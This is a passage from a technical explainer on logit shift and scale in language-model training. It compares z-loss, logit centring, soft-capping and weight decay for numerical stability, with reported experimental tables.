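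The source of the harmful rounding is less certain. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to errors in the logits. They also tried Barron and colleagues' corrected cross-entropy, which repairs only the later calculation of the loss and its gradient. With full BF16, all five runs still failed, but later. In the mixed setting, none of the five failed within the 16 billion tokens, although the logits kept growing. Errors in the gradient therefore seem to contribute to the failures in the mixed setting, which is the usual one for large models.

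Centring, which subtracts μ from every output embedding after each step, gives an independent reason to blame rounding. If the input and output embeddings are separate and there is no weight decay, centring would not affect training in exact arithmetic, because the gradients, and therefore Adam's running averages and updates, would stay the same. Yet when Stollenwerk and colleagues ran such models in BF16, centring made them much more stable, which only numerical error can explain.

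The ideal flow thus ignores the shift, as the simplex view predicts, but training in finite precision does not. In the runs trained on cross-entropy alone, a wrong total mass cannot itself cause the harm, because that loss never compares the mass with a target. The evidence is limited because both groups used small models and unusually high learning rates to provoke failures quickly. Chen and colleagues caution that their findings may not fully transfer to spikes in larger models under normal settings. However, longer training also makes the problem worse, and developers now often train on far more data than is optimal for a fixed amount of computation.

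### Z-loss as a penalty on mass

The softmax denominator Z = Σ exp(z_i) is the mass of the positive scores. Z-loss adds

λ (log Z)²

to the cross-entropy, usually with λ = 10⁻⁴. The penalty is zero when the mass is 1, and the logits are then exactly the log-probabilities. In the scale-invariant metric, where a pure change of mass has length |dM/M|, the distance from mass Z to mass 1 is |log Z|. So z-loss is λ times the squared distance from the scores to the simplex. The extended KL divergence has a mass term with a similar effect, Z − 1 − log Z, which is close to ½(log Z)² near Z = 1. The usual z-loss is 5,000 times weaker there.

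Since the gradient of log Z is the vector p of softmax probabilities, the gradient of the penalty is

2λ log Z · p

The gradient's entries sum to 2λ log Z, so the loss now has a slope along the common shift of the logits. Gradient descent lowers the average logit when Z is above 1 and raises it when Z is below 1.

But the penalty lowers some logits more than others. On the chicken image, log Z is 2.57 and the gradient of the penalty is (1.1, 3.5, 0.5) × 10⁻⁴. This is the sum of an equal change for every class, 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, and a remainder, (−0.6, 1.8, −1.2) × 10⁻⁴, that changes the probabilities. Descent on the penalty therefore makes the chicken less probable. With a large vocabulary, the equal part is tiny. If one of 50,000 tokens has a probability of 0.9, it receives 90% of the gradient, and the equal part accounts for less than 0.01% of the gradient's squared length.

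This side effect need not bias the final prediction. Suppose that the logits can take any values and that every entry of the target q is positive. At a minimum of the combined loss,

p − q + 2λ log Z · p = 0

Summing over the classes gives log Z = 0, and then p = q. Z-loss thus selects one of the many logit vectors that give the right probabilities. A real network has to compromise between many predictions, so the penalty can affect those predictions.

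Logits with mass 1 also need not be centred on zero. Kim writes log Z as the mean logit plus the log-mass of the centred logits, so a negative mean can cancel a large centred log-mass. For the chicken image, subtracting 2.57 from every logit gives mass 1 and a mean of −1.41. For a uniform prediction over Stollenwerk and colleagues' vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, the z-loss penalty is zero when every logit is −10.8. It is also zero when one logit is 0 and all the others are minus infinity, so z-loss does not prevent individual logits from becoming extremely negative.

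The penalty also changes the gradient that reaches earlier layers. With cross-entropy alone, the embeddings' common component μ drops out of the gradient with respect to the hidden state. The corresponding z-loss gradient, 2λ log Z · Σ p_i e_i, contains μ because the p_i sum to one rather than zero. A large μ can therefore produce large updates throughout the network.

The z-loss calculation is itself sensitive to rounding. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, used z-loss to train OLMo 2, a family of open language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They had two implementations, one from the optimised Flash Attention library and one in ordinary PyTorch. Both gave the same penalty but different gradients, and the z-loss curves of the two runs drifted apart. Walsh and colleagues suspected a difference in precision. The drift did not affect cross-entropy or test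 performance, but they still retrained from the point where the curves diverged.

Kim's tests of similar code support that suspicion. Reusing the statistics from the forward pass removed one source of disagreement, but it could not restore the precision lost by storing the logits in fewer bits. Two programs that compute the same penalty therefore may not train a model in the same way.

### Centring compared with z-loss

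Centring the logits subtracts their mean, which removes the common shift, whereas z-loss penalises some values of that shift. For the chicken image, centring gives the logits (−0.17, 1.03, −0.87), whose mass is 4.08. Centring has no coefficient to tune, and in exact arithmetic it does not change the probabilities or their gradients.

Stollenwerk and colleagues compared the two in models with 16 to 221 million parameters, each trained on 13.1 billion tokens at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3. For each model size, they measured how far the final loss at each learning rate exceeded the lowest final loss, then averaged these differences. A lower average means the choice of learning rate matters less. They also tested a penalty on the squared length of μ and soft-capping, which replaces each logit z with 30 tanh(z/30) to keep it between −30 and 30.

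| Method | 16 million parameters | 57 million | 221 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.306 | 0.508 | 0.412 |
| Weight decay | 0.211 | 0.102 | 0.253 |
| Z-loss | 0.054 | 0.235 | 0.109 |
| Soft-capping | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.073 |
| Penalty on μ | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.056 |
| Centring | 0.028 | 0.041 | 0.061 |

Centring did better than z-loss at all five sizes, including the two that the table omits. Part of centring's advantage came from the choice of λ for z-loss. With λ = 0.1 instead of 10⁻⁴, z-loss improved to 0.047 on the 57-million-parameter model but only to 0.101 on the largest, and with λ = 100 training failed badly. The penalty on μ worked about equally well for every λ from 10⁻⁴ to 100. Whether a run diverges depends partly on chance, so Stollenwerk and colleagues do not rank the last three methods against each other.

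Chen and colleagues found a smaller difference. They trained models with 404 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.15, using five random seeds per method. The average final loss was 3.916 with AdamW alone, 3.214 with z-loss and 3.208 with centring. In single runs at higher learning rates, training failed at 0.21 with centring but not with z-loss, and failed with both at 0.25 and 0.3. The models were prone to sudden spikes because their normalisation layers had no adjustable scale, so these results do not directly contradict the earlier comparison. But they give little reason to think that centring is always more stable.

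The group proposes using ordinary gradient descent with momentum for the last layer only. This method does not rescale weights individually, so the updates still sum to zero. Training remained stable at every learning rate up to 0.3, where the loss was 3.167. The method also changes how quickly the model learns rare tokens, so the improvement may not come from the shift alone. With full BF16 in the 28-million-parameter models, it avoided spikes but ended with a noticeably higher loss than z-loss or centring.

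Kim's experiment shows how the two corrections affect gradients. Starting from the published GPT-2 model, Kim continued training on 39 million tokens, with a z-loss whose target for log Z was log V instead of zero. In the table, the mass error is the 99.9th percentile, across predictions, of the distance between log Z and this target. The amplification is the 99th percentile of the factor by which the last layer lengthens the z-loss gradient when it is backpropagated to the hidden state. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy, so lower is better.

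| Method | Perplexity | Mass error | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 21.05 | 246.8 | 26.4 |
| Centring | 21.04 | 32.8 | 17.0 |
| Z-loss | 21.07 | 21.8 | 26.3 |
| Both | 21.04 | 20.3 | 16.8 |

Z-loss corrected the mass but left the amplification unchanged, because the embeddings kept their large common component. When Kim made the penalty ten times stronger, the 99th-percentile gradient norm was 47.8, compared with 5.6 without z-loss and 5.7 with both z-loss and centring. The predictions were about equally good in all these cases. However, centring raised the amplification from 2.7 to 4.4 in Pythia-1B, whose shift was already small.

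When training uses both logit centring and z-loss, z-loss acts only on the relative logits. Its gradient with respect to the original logits is 2λ log Z_c · (p − 1/V), where Z_c is the sum of the exponentials of the centred logits, and the entries of p − 1/V sum to zero. If the target is log V instead of zero, log Z_c − log V replaces log Z_c in the gradient, and the loss penalises predictions for departing from uniform, which restricts the model's confidence.

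### Shift and scale

Reports of "logit growth" often combine two different changes. For V logits,

Σ z_i² = V (mean² + variance)

so the norm of the logits can grow because they all move in one direction or because they spread apart. Only the first change is a common shift. Doubling the centred logits of the chicken image changes the prediction from (0.21, 0.69, 0.10) to (0.08, 0.90, 0.02), in any arithmetic. Centring cannot prevent this growth in scale, and z-loss can leave room for it by lowering the mean.

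Chen and colleagues analysed one loss spike that came mainly from the scale of the logits. After a passage ending in "Command", the model should have predicted "ery" to complete "Commandery". Instead, it gave the unrelated ending "ible" a logit of 782, and the loss was 610. The standard deviation of the logits was 122. Replacing "Command" with a comma, while keeping the same target, reduced the standard deviation to 6.9 and the loss to 12.7. Subtracting the mean from the original logits would have left the loss at 610.

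Unlike the shift, the scale can grow because the loss on one-hot labels keeps falling as the gaps between the logits widen. Barron and colleagues found that when training with Adam, weight decay eventually stops this growth at a level that depends on ε, a small constant in Adam's denominator that prevents division by zero. As the correct logit's lead grows, the gradient shrinks exponentially, and once it is much smaller than ε, Adam's steps shrink too. The lead then settles at about log(1/ε), which is 18.4 for the usual ε = 10⁻⁸. In their small networks, this prediction held over many orders of magnitude of ε, and without weight decay the lead continued to grow.
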